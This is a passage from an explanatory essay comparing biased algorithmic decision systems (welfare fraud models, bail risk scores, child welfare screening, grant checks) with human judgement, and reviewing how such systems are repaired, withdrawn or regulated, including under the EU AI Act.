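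The reporters tested the model by changing one characteristic at a time. When they recorded everyone in the data as speaking poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they recorded everyone as speaking good Dutch. Recording everyone as a woman instead of a man raised the number of people flagged by a quarter. The reporters did not have the results of investigations by group, so they could not calculate error rates as they later did for Amsterdam. Their tests show which characteristics raised a person's score, but not whether the higher scores were wrong.

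The training data was seriously unrepresentative. Age was the model's most important input, but the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. About half of the people in the training data had broken the rules, compared with 21% of those the city investigated at random.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) traces the Rotterdam model's bias against migrant mothers to decades of Dutch welfare policy. It argues that a critical reading of the input list would have revealed this bias before launch, without running the model. The argument is convincing for Rotterdam, where gender and language were on the list. Such a reading would have helped less in Amsterdam, where the developers had removed the obvious categories but the first model still wrongly flagged migrants more often.

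### What the pilot left unanswered

The Smart Check pilot tested one correction to one model in one city for only a few months. Its failure does not show that reweighting always fails, or that a higher threshold and a more consistent label would have produced the same reversal. Other public bodies offer little further evidence. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service, notes that independent evaluations of deployed welfare and employment systems are still rare.

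Investigators looked mostly at people whom the model or a colleague already suspected, so the city could not tell how common errors were among everyone else. This was the main uncertainty, and a longer pilot of the same kind would not have resolved it. Random checks would provide the missing information, and if investigators did not know why each case had been selected, their suspicions about the people the model had flagged would affect the results less.

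The city has since planned something similar for its human process. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter drafted for the council in mid-2024, Groot Wassink wrote that the enforcement department would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion, to find out whether bias affects its work.

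## Comparisons with the human decisions the systems replace

When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, welfare applications went back to caseworkers, who had their own biases. An organisation that withdraws a scoring system usually returns the decision to the people who made it before, so the case for withdrawal depends partly on how well they decide. Researchers have studied this most closely in American bail hearings, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release a defendant before trial, and on what terms.

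### The argument against returning to human judgement

In August 2018, more than a hundred civil rights organisations declared that courts should not use risk assessment tools in pretrial decisions. Campaigners in Pennsylvania had also stalled a sentencing tool that state law required. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) argues that rejecting such tools will probably make racial inequality worse. She argues that all prediction projects the past into the future. If police have arrested Black people more often than white people, a model of arrests will predict more arrests for Black people, and so will a judge who takes criminal records into account. In her comparison, the model is a precise mirror and the judge a cloudy one, so a court that discards the model keeps the inequality but can no longer see it clearly.

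Judges may also give too much weight to the current charge or to a case they remember, and they may hold racial biases they are unaware of. A judge may not know why a defendant seemed dangerous, whereas an analyst can run a model on thousands of cases and measure the disparity. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) develop this into a legal argument. To decide whether a person discriminated, a court usually has to infer motives from scattered decisions. With an algorithm, investigators can examine the training data and the choice of target, then change one input at a time and see how the result changes, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's fraud model.

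This advantage depends on access, which owners often refuse. COMPAS is a trade secret, and MIT Technology Review points out that people can contest a judge's decision but cannot question how the tool reached its score. Mayson expects disclosure to improve. She concedes that people may defer to a score more than they should because it seems scientific, and that one bad algorithm can do more widespread damage than one bad judge. Courts nearly always add scores to judges' own assessments of risk instead of replacing them, and Mayson thinks this will probably compound the disparities of both.

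### The record of bail judges

Several studies support Mayson's low opinion of unaided judgement. New York courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used this to estimate how risky Black and white defendants were on average, including those whom judges had jailed. Differences in risk explained only about a third of the racial gap in release rates. They attribute the other two-thirds to the judges' decisions, and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination (using race as a clue to risk).

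In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang studied defendants in Miami and Philadelphia whom judges released but came close to detaining. If judges held both races to the same standard, white and Black defendants in this borderline group should have been about equally likely to be rearrested before their cases ended. The white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested, so judges had been taking larger risks on them. A working paper co-written by Mullainathan reports that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's decisions vary from day to day.

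It is less clear that scores predict much better than people do. Dressel and Farid showed 400 online volunteers short descriptions of real defendants, 50 each, and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The volunteers were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a replication with nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was widest when volunteers were not told after each answer whether they were right. Bail judges rarely get such prompt feedback, so the later experiments without it resemble their work more closely. Neither study tested judges, and both counted only recorded reoffending, so they share the weakness of the arrest data.

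### A simulation of bail decisions in New York

The most influential evidence for replacing human judgement comes from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, and trained a model to predict who would miss a court date if released. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for short. It is the relevant outcome in New York, where judges base their decisions on whether a defendant would fail to appear (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*).

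The main difficulty was that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing lenient and strict judges, who receive similar cases. If a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100, the researchers can use the model to select ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, leaving 80 free. Court records show how all 80 behaved, so the researchers can compare them with the strict judge's 80 without guessing. If fewer of the model's 80 missed court, the model's selection was better than the strict judge's.

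Comparing lenient and strict judges can test a model only when the model jails more people than a lenient judge does. To simulate replacing judges entirely, the researchers also had to estimate how people whom judges had jailed would have behaved if released. They assumed that these people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But judges may have jailed some of them because of something said in court that is missing from the data, which would make the estimate too optimistic. The comparison of lenient and strict judges doesn't rely on this assumption, and it also favoured the model.

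Narayanan quotes the paper's main results. The model would have cut "crime" by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in "crime". The paper reports that racial disparities could fall at the same time. Anyone who accepts the court's aim should take these results seriously, because they suggest that judges jail many people who would have come back to court and release others who would not.

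The simulation's gains are reductions in recorded failures to appear, so they don't support using the model if one rejects that target. A record of a missed hearing doesn't distinguish a defendant who fled from one who could not find childcare. If such obstacles affect one group more, a model can predict the record better than judges do and still wrongly predict who is likely to flee. The simulation cannot measure that error because it scores both judges and the model against the same record.

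The simulation also counts every departure from the predicted ranking as a mistake. Narayanan cites research by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that judges often override risk scores for moral reasons, such as the lower culpability of young defendants. The simulation therefore misclassifies a judge's decision to knowingly release a risky 18-year-old as a prediction error. A better choice of whom to jail also won't persuade readers who object to jailing people for what they might do.

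### Kentucky's mandatory scores

The simulation assumes that the model's choices take effect, whereas in real courts judges decide how far to follow a score. Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examines more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits over the following years. Missed court dates and pretrial crime rose a little.

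White defendants gained more statewide because of differences between counties. According to the passage Narayanan quotes, release rates rose by similar amounts for both races within individual counties. In a hypothetical example, a rural county with 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants raises its release rate by 10 points for everybody, while a city with 50 of each raises its rate by 2 points for everybody. Across the two places, the release rate rises by about 7 points for white defendants and about 3 for Black defendants, although no judge has treated the races differently. To close the statewide gap, the state would have had to change how its judges responded to the scores, because engineers could not have closed it by recalibrating them.

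Stevenson's comparison was not an experiment, so other changes in Kentucky's courts could have affected the results. It is still good evidence that a score's accuracy on past records does not predict what happens after a court adopts the score.

### The Dane County trial

Unlike Kentucky, Dane County, Wisconsin, ran an experiment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly selected half of first hearings. The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A local formula then converts these scores into a recommendation for either cash bail, which the defendant has to pay to go free, or release on a signature.

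*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of all defendants in the group with scores committed new crimes, compared with 27% in the group without, a difference well within chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

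An earlier analysis of partial data, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found no substantial effect on racial differences, but it found signs that the score made commissioners more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated risky.

Griffin and colleagues offer two likely explanations for the lack of effect but are certain of neither. The PSA may have predicted badly in Dane County, where defendants with high failure-to-appear scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. Or bail itself may do very little. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after signing a bond but not after receiving cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided, so even a perfect score could have improved few outcomes.

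Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the trial to compare commissioners alone, commissioners with the score, and the score alone. They analysed 1,891 first arrests, from about 40% of the cases enrolled. Randomisation let them compare mistakes in the two halves of the trial without knowing what any individual given cash bail would otherwise have done. Apart from chance, both halves contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If the records show that commissioners with the score released more of those people, they must have imposed needless cash bail on fewer.

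They found no significant difference in mistakes between commissioners who saw the score and those who didn't. Their best rule was to show the score only for defendants with many risk factors, which would have raised the share of correct decisions by only about one percentage point.

The court never let the score decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for that comparison. In the 943 hearings without the score, the commissioner set cash bail in 89 where the formula would have recommended release. Nobody can observe how those 89 people would have behaved under that recommendation. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the limits of the range come from assuming either that all such people would have misbehaved or that none would have. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining both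 halves of the trial.

Even at the most favourable end of the range, using the score alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners imposed, especially for non-white defendants. It also would not have missed significantly fewer people who went on to misbehave. For violent crime, the commissioners were the better choice even if one missed crime counts as almost three times as bad as one needless cash bail. The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model from 2024, to decide the same cases. It too was harsher than the commissioners, though a result from a model that old is weak evidence of what current ones would do.

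A memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the Dane County court would print the score for every eligible defendant from January 2020, four years before the final report.

### The same score with harsher judges

A second trial shows how much these results depend on the judges. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges also received the PSA at random. Utah judges made their first decision from paper files, without a hearing or any argument from lawyers. The published counts from the two trials give these rates of release without cash bail:

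| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the PSA and local formula | 64% | 65% |
| Decided by judges or commissioners without the PSA | 75% | 18% |
| Decided by judges or commissioners with the PSA | 74% | 24% |

The score's recommendations were about equally lenient in Dane County and Utah, but the human decisions were not. Following the recommendations would have meant more cash bail in Dane County and far less in Utah. The defendants and the local formulas differed, so the table is not a controlled comparison of judges. It does show that a finding that "the algorithm is harsher than humans" in one court may not apply in another.

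Utah judges who saw the score released noticeably more people than judges who did not. The published rates imply that about 17% of defendants whose judges saw the score were rearrested within two years, compared with about 16% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Whether the score improved decisions depends on how much harm cash bail does. Imai and colleagues tried many possible weights and found that the more harm they assigned to cash bail, the more often decisions made with the score were better. Under other weights the result was ambiguous.

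A system's harshness also depends partly on where officials set the threshold. Dane County could have raised the threshold for recommending cash bail until the formula matched its commissioners' rate. This technical correction would have removed some of the needless bail, but it would not have made the scores better at distinguishing between defendants. The New York simulation avoided this problem by holding the jailing rate fixed. In comparisons that don't, a badly placed threshold can look like bad prediction.

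### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool when somebody reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The tool gives the family a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, and a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The score reflects the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. Because the same agency makes removal decisions, the score may carry over the agency's past biases.

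Studies of the tool's effect on racial gaps seem to disagree. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), draws on four years of screening decisions and interviews with the workers. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for information the algorithm lacked. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped develop the tool, compared decisions before and after the county introduced it. They concluded that it had reduced racial disparities among children with similar levels of risk.

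Both conclusions can be true because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with a hypothetical county without workers. Their result is a strong argument against full automation, but it does not show that workers would have had a smaller gap without the tool. The comparison over time is more direct evidence about the effect of withdrawing the tool, although other changes in the county could have contributed to the result. The studies also measured different things. A gap in investigation rates among all children can persist even when children with the same score are treated equally. If the score overstates the risk to Black children, equal treatment at each score would conceal that bias.

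### When to repair, when to withdraw and what else to try

Comparisons with human decisions support repairing a system if people make worse decisions without it, according to a measure that does not share the system's errors, and if they would use the repaired version. The cost algorithm used in American hospitals partly meets these conditions, since the doctors who reviewed its selections did little to correct its bias. But those doctors were choosing among patients the score had already sorted, so nobody knows how well they would have chosen without it.

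Withdrawing a score is easier to justify when it brings no measurable benefit. In Dane County, commissioners without the PSA did as well as commissioners with it, so the county would have lost little by dropping it. In Utah, dropping the same tool would return defendants to judges who demanded cash bail or detention in more than 80% of cases. Someone who thinks cash bail does serious harm should hesitate to recommend dropping the PSA there, even if it predicts poorly.

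Unlike people who cite her argument simply to defend algorithms, Mayson accepts that poor human decisions do not justify predicting an outcome that nobody can measure fairly. If a court has no data that fairly represent serious crime, she argues, it has no basis for predicting serious crime, and it should not predict "any arrest" just because arrests are easier to count. This rules out predictions by judges as well as by models. A court that withdrew its risk score but let judges keep jailing people on their own estimates would still be doing what she objects to.

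One alternative to both the complex model and the unaided judge is a short rule that anyone can read. *Psychological AI* describes a method called select-regress-and-round, in which analysts pick the few most useful facts, fit a regression, and round the results to small whole numbers that a judge can add up in court. The researchers who devised it built a bail rule from just two facts, a defendant's age and number of past missed court dates. They estimated that the rule would do better than judges and about as well as a machine learning model with all the available data. Publishing such a rule removes the secrecy of COMPAS, but the rule has the same target, so any label bias remains.

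Courts can also change how they respond to risk. Mayson would have them offer support instead of restraint wherever possible, so that defendants with high scores would get help and false alarms would do less harm. To reduce missed hearings, a court could send every defendant a reminder, which requires no prediction. Imai and colleagues propose estimating how a decision would change each person's behaviour, since paying bail may not make a high-risk defendant any less likely to offend. If courts kept cash bail, they could use these estimates to limit it to the few people it might deter, who made up about one in twenty defendants in Dane County.

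## Systems withdrawn by their owners, by courts or by law

In 2022 the Associated Press reported concerns about racial bias in Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool. The county kept the tool, but within two weeks of the story Oregon decided to stop using a similar one it had piloted for four years. A US senator had already asked the state about racial bias. Oregon's hotline staff switched to a structured questionnaire.

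Oregon's case is one of 40 that Johnson and colleagues (2024) used in *The Fall of an Algorithm* to study how organisations come to abandon algorithms. They count a system as abandoned if somebody with power over it decides to stop designing, developing or using it because of the harm it does or might do. They searched research articles, the web and three databases of AI incidents, and talked to activists and academics, to find algorithms that owners had abandoned or that critics had said should be abandoned. From these they chose cases that covered a range of uses and had enough public documentation for a timeline, and they stopped adding cases when further ones raised no new themes.

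By early 2024, 24 of the 40 systems had been withdrawn in at least one place. Well-documented cases are probably the ones that attracted the most attention, so this share is not a success rate for campaigns. The count also includes partial withdrawals, such as that of PredPol, a policing product that some cities dropped while dozens of others still had contracts.

### How a campaign unfolds

Johnson and colleagues divide the campaigns into six phases, which can overlap, repeat or be missing. In the first, discovery, people learn that a system exists or does harm. Pittsburgh had experimented with predictive policing for more than a year before a public report revealed it. In the next phase, diagnosis, critics collect evidence. When Missouri planned a new formula for allocating home care, legal aid groups and researchers worked with nurses who filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate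 the formula's effects before it came into use.

Critics then publicise their findings (dissemination) and the owner responds (dialogue), sometimes with hostility. When an activist posted that a chatbot run by an American eating disorder charity had given her harmful advice, a vice president of the charity accused her of lying, then retracted the accusation after other users objected.

In the decision phase, the owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or withdraws it, or a court, regulator or legislature forces its withdrawal. Owners chose most of the withdrawals in the study, and many had tried repairs first. The researchers counted some redesigns as repairs. After investigators found flaws in Epic's sepsis prediction model, which several hundred American hospitals were using, the company changed the model's inputs and target. It also recommended that hospitals train the new version on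 their own patients' records.

The last phase, death, covers what happens after a withdrawal. Most owners did not revisit decisions they had already made with the system. British exam boards were an exception. After student protests in 2020, they cancelled grades set by an algorithm and issued new ones based on teachers' assessments. A withdrawn product can also continue elsewhere. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using it, and another policing company later bought some of its technology.

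### What made withdrawal faster or slower

The researchers identify seven factors that affected whether an owner withdrew a system and how long it took:

| Factor | Made withdrawal easier or faster | Made it harder or slower |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | They use the product themselves | An organisation scores them, perhaps without their knowledge |
| Purpose | The owner states it, so critics can dispute it | The owner keeps it vague or hidden |
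| Dependence | The system stands alone, like a chatbot | Other procedures rely on it |
| Public notice | The owner announces its plans before launch | The public finds out months or years later |
| Access | Outsiders can test the system | Only staff can run it |
| Publicity | Criticism spreads in the press or online | The owner settles complaints in private |
| Law | A rule bans the specific use | Critics have to argue from older, general laws |

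These patterns come from comparing timelines, so it's hard to separate the factors. A chatbot, for instance, is a standalone system, anyone can test it, and a complaint about it can easily go viral. Few owners publicly explained their decisions, and Johnson and colleagues suspect that some had other reasons, such as financial forecasts or pressure from shareholders.

None of the seven factors measures how much harm a system did or whether its replacement did less. The 24 withdrawals therefore show the effect of pressure, but not whether withdrawal was right. A harmful system may stay in use for years if outsiders cannot test it, and a useful one may be dropped after a few weeks of bad publicity. Oregon's decision may have been correct, but the speed with which it was made is not evidence of that.

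*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a report from the Data Justice Lab, covers a larger collection of 61 systems, all of them government systems, in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. According to the summary that Whittaker and Taylor reproduce, governments cancelled systems that missed their goals, caused serious harm or met significant opposition. Carnegie UK (2022), which published the report, describes the 61 projects as "cancelled or paused", so some may have resumed.

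Bias is only one possible reason for withdrawing a system. An owner loses little by dropping a system that fails at its task, so that decision is easier than withdrawing one that does what the owner wants. Amsterdam had little to lose by dropping Smart Check after its pilot, because the system was barely better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating.

### Arkansas's home-care formula

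Arkansas's formula for home care may have been such a system. Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set each person's hours. The state then introduced an algorithm called RUGs, which sorted people into groups based on an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Many people with chronic disabilities lost hours they depended on, and nobody could tell them why. One of them wrote asking the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment.

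State officials resisted, and the people affected, their lawyers and journalists worked for about three years to end the system. A state court invalidated the formula because Arkansas had not followed the required procedure for adopting it, including proper public notice. The ruling did not rest on the number of hours the formula allocated, so in principle a state could adopt an equally harsh formula by following the correct procedure.

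The state had relied on the algorithm to allocate care, and Johnson and colleagues describe officials scrambling to create a new process and train assessors after the withdrawal. Since 2019, nurses have worked out hours using a table of standard times for tasks such as bathing and dressing. This is a redesign rather than a return to the old system. The table still limits nurses' discretion, but a patient who loses hours can see which task accounts for the change.

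Three plaintiffs received a settlement of $460,000, while hundreds of other people with similar cuts received nothing. The state paid the full amount, with no contribution from interRAI, which had developed the algorithm. Such lawsuits are also expensive to bring. In a similar case in Idaho, the plaintiffs' legal team spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time before reaching a settlement that restored people's original care budgets.

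The purpose of such formulas matters as much as their errors. Some owners in the study valued automation because they thought human assessors had "too much empathy" to cut hours. If a state wants to spend less on care, engineers could make the formula cut every group's hours equally, and people would still go without help they need.

### Amazon's recruitment model

Amazon abandoned its recruitment model before the public knew it existed. Reuters reported in October 2018 that a team at the company began building software in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised the ratings for technical jobs were biased against women. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and CVs from graduates of two women's colleges.

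Amazon first tried a technical correction. Its engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to those terms, but had no guarantee that the programs wouldn't disadvantage women in other ways.

Besides being biased, the software recommended unqualified people for many kinds of jobs, and its results seemed almost random. Executives lost hope in the project, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Despite its fame, the case is therefore limited evidence that a company will give up a useful model because it is biased.

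Recruiters went on choosing applicants. According to Reuters, they had looked at the software's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon kept a much reduced version of the software for simple chores such as deleting duplicate profiles, and formed a new team to try automated screening again, with a focus on diversity. Nobody outside the company could compare the model's bias with the recruiters' own. As far as Johnson and colleagues know, Amazon never reviewed the CVs the software had rejected.

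### Spain's VioGén

Spain revised VioGén, a system its Interior Ministry has run since 2007, instead of withdrawing it. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police officers answer a set of questions in the system. The software then estimates the risk of further violence, and the risk level determines how much protection the police provide. Critics said it underestimated the danger and left women without protection from men who went on to attack them.

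Eticas, an independent non-profit organisation, wanted to audit the system but lacked access to its data, so it interviewed women who had been through the assessment. In its 2022 audit, Eticas reported that officers could raise the risk level but kept the software's result in about 95% of cases. Interviews can show how women experienced the assessment and whether they understood the questions, but not how often the software is wrong across all the cases it handles.

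In 2019 the ministry had already added a separate scale for the risk of homicide. In January 2025 it introduced VioGén 2 and removed the lowest risk category, "unappreciated" (no appreciable risk), so every active case now counts as at least low risk. Whether this protects more women depends on what the police do in low-risk cases.

The case for withdrawing VioGén is less straightforward than it was in Arkansas, where the algorithm took away help that people had been receiving. Without VioGén, Spanish police would still have to decide whom to protect with their limited staff. They might spot dangers that the questionnaire misses, but they rarely overrule the software, so there is little evidence of how well they would judge alone. A fair test would have to compare women's safety with and without VioGén, as the bail trials did for defendants.

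### The Dutch courts and SyRI

Courts can stop a system without deciding whether it predicts well. SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch public bodies combine their records on residents, such as tax, benefits and housing data. Software compared the records with a risk model and identified people officials might investigate for fraud. The authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. Civil rights organisations, a trade union federation and two well-known writers took the state to court.

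On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that preventing fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. But they found the law too opaque to strike the fair balance the Convention requires between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives. The state would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so nobody outside government could check how the system worked. The state also did not automatically tell residents that SyRI had processed their data.

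The judges also saw a risk that SyRI would discriminate against people with low incomes or a migrant background, because the authorities used it only in certain neighbourhoods. They did not find that it had done so. Recalibrating the scores would therefore not have answered the court's objection, but disclosing the model and adding safeguards might have. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. In 2024 parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

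Johnson and colleagues say the Dutch ruling stopped an algorithm that had falsely predicted benefits fraud by thousands of low-income residents. They seem to confuse SyRI with the childcare benefits scandal, which was a separate affair but shaped Dutch attitudes to Smart Check and Rotterdam's model. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 it helped select claims for checking with a risk model whose inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered affected parents €30,000 each.

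Removing nationality from the model would have changed whom the authority checked, but not what happened to them afterwards. Parents could have to repay a whole year's benefits, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. If checks had been spread perfectly evenly, the same rule would have ruined different families. Preventing that harm required changing what the authority did after the model flagged someone.

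### South Africa's checks on relief grants

South Africa's courts are considering an automated system that decides who receives the Social Relief of Distress grant, which the government introduced in May 2020 to support people with no other income during the pandemic. The grant now pays R370 a month, about $23. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that regulations issued in April 2022 required people to apply online and, in many cases, treated the result of an automated check as final. The number of recipients fell to 5.6 million that year, although the government had estimated the target group at about 18.3 million.

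The checks compare applicants with government databases and look for income in their bank accounts. *A peak behind South Africa's digitalised grants system* (May, 2026) reports that the state has contracted commercial banks to do part of this work. Such checks don't require a trained model, but they can fail in the same way as a model with a bad target. They use bank deposits as a proxy for income, but Gaffley points out that a deposit may be a loan or money held for somebody else. The income limit is R624 a month, so a person with no earnings who borrows R700 from a cousin could lose the grant.

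In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria declared several of the regulations unconstitutional, including those that authorised the automated bank and database checks. Judge Leonard Twala ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income limit progressively, in line with the cost of living. He also ruled that gifts and one-off payments should not count as income. Raising the limit would let more people qualify but would not stop loans being counted as wages. Changing what counts as income addresses that error directly, and in-person applications would help people who cannot get online.

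The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports the arguments. A lawyer for the Treasury said checks were necessary to prevent fraud and wasted spending. The lawyer for the social development department and the grants agency said about 15 million people were on the system, and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected.

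The concern about workload is reasonable. If each check took five minutes, checking 15 million people every month would require about 7,800 full-time staff. That is a reason to keep automated checks, but it doesn't explain why someone without a phone cannot apply at an office. One judge asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help there. The government replied that its offices had self-service kiosks and that it ran call centres and outreach programmes.

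The applicants' figures also cast doubt on appeals as a safeguard. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that they told the court the databases had a 33% error rate, meaning wrongful exclusions, and that 99% of appeals failed. If a third of exclusions are wrong and people with good cases are at least as likely to appeal as others, far more than 1% of appeals should succeed. An appeal that consults the same outdated database would repeat the original mistake. The figures come from one side, and the court has not yet ruled on them.

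The judges reserved their decision and had still not delivered it on 25 November 2026, when *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the government was delaying a permanent income support policy until they ruled. About 8 million people receive the grant, which will continue until March 2028. At the time of the hearing, the agency was still checking applicants' bank accounts every month.

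### Prohibited and high-risk uses in the EU

Legislation can ban systems before anyone is harmed and sues. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk and prohibits those in the top category, however accurate or even-handed the system is. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and predicting whether an individual will commit a crime. The ban on crime prediction applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. A tool that assesses reoffending partly from a person's criminal record can instead fall into the high-risk category.

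High-risk uses include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's creditworthiness, and many systems that decide on access to public benefits. These uses are legal if the provider and the organisation using the system meet certain requirements. Providers must look for biases in their data that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. They must also keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. An organisation can therefore keep a biased hiring model if it manages the bias, but a prohibited practice remains illegal even if the bias is corrected.

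An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in 2026. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The main rules for high-risk uses would otherwise have applied from 2 August. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

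| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Ninth prohibition, on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment, credit and public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is partly due to European standards bodies not having finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems. Until December 2027, an employer can use a biased CV-sorting model without breaking the Act's rules on high-risk systems, although discrimination and data protection law already apply.

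The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health records, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems, and the amendment extends it to organisations that use those systems and to other AI systems and models. Auditors need records of group membership, so the change could help them find bad targets as well as unequal error rates.

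Organisations that use sensitive data to correct bias must meet strict conditions. One is that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends. Amsterdam's correction worked in tests but failed in the live pilot. An organisation that had deleted its data after a successful test would have to collect it again to discover such a failure.

*Beyond Debiasing*, a 2021 report by Agathe Balayn and Seda Gürses for the campaign network European Digital Rights, argues that EU policy relies too heavily on debiasing, the technical correction of data and models. It objects that policymakers were treating discrimination as a fault for engineers to fix, which lets technology companies define both the problem and the solution. This approach also draws attention away from whether an institution should use the system at all and who benefits when it does. Johnson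 and colleagues similarly describe repair as the dominant approach in research and policy proposals.

The criticism applies to the new article on sensitive data, which concerns only detecting and correcting bias, but it is less fair as a criticism of the whole Act. The Act bans certain uses completely and requires providers of high-risk systems to state their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. A company that used medical spending to represent need for care, for example, would have to say so. A regulator could then spot a bad target, but the Act does not clearly require the company to choose a better one.

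Checking for bias is also technically harder than a legal duty to do so suggests. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reports that standard fairness measures often flag differences in small groups that are only noise, while fixed limits can miss real disparities in large ones. A company could therefore correct chance variation and still approve a model that disadvantages thousands of people.

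Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendment postponed the rules without solving this. The delay satisfies neither Raposo, who would ease the burden on these systems, nor Balayn and Gürses, who want lawmakers to question more of their uses.

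## Moral arguments for and against repairing a biased system

Balayn and Gürses's complaint about debiasing relies on a moral argument that many critics of technical correction share. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Technical correction brings a system's outputs closer to its target, or spreads the errors more evenly between groups.
2. In some systems the target is unjust, or the organisation uses the scores for an unjust purpose.
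3. Technical correction leaves the target and the use as they were.
4. So in these systems, technical correction leaves the injustice in place.

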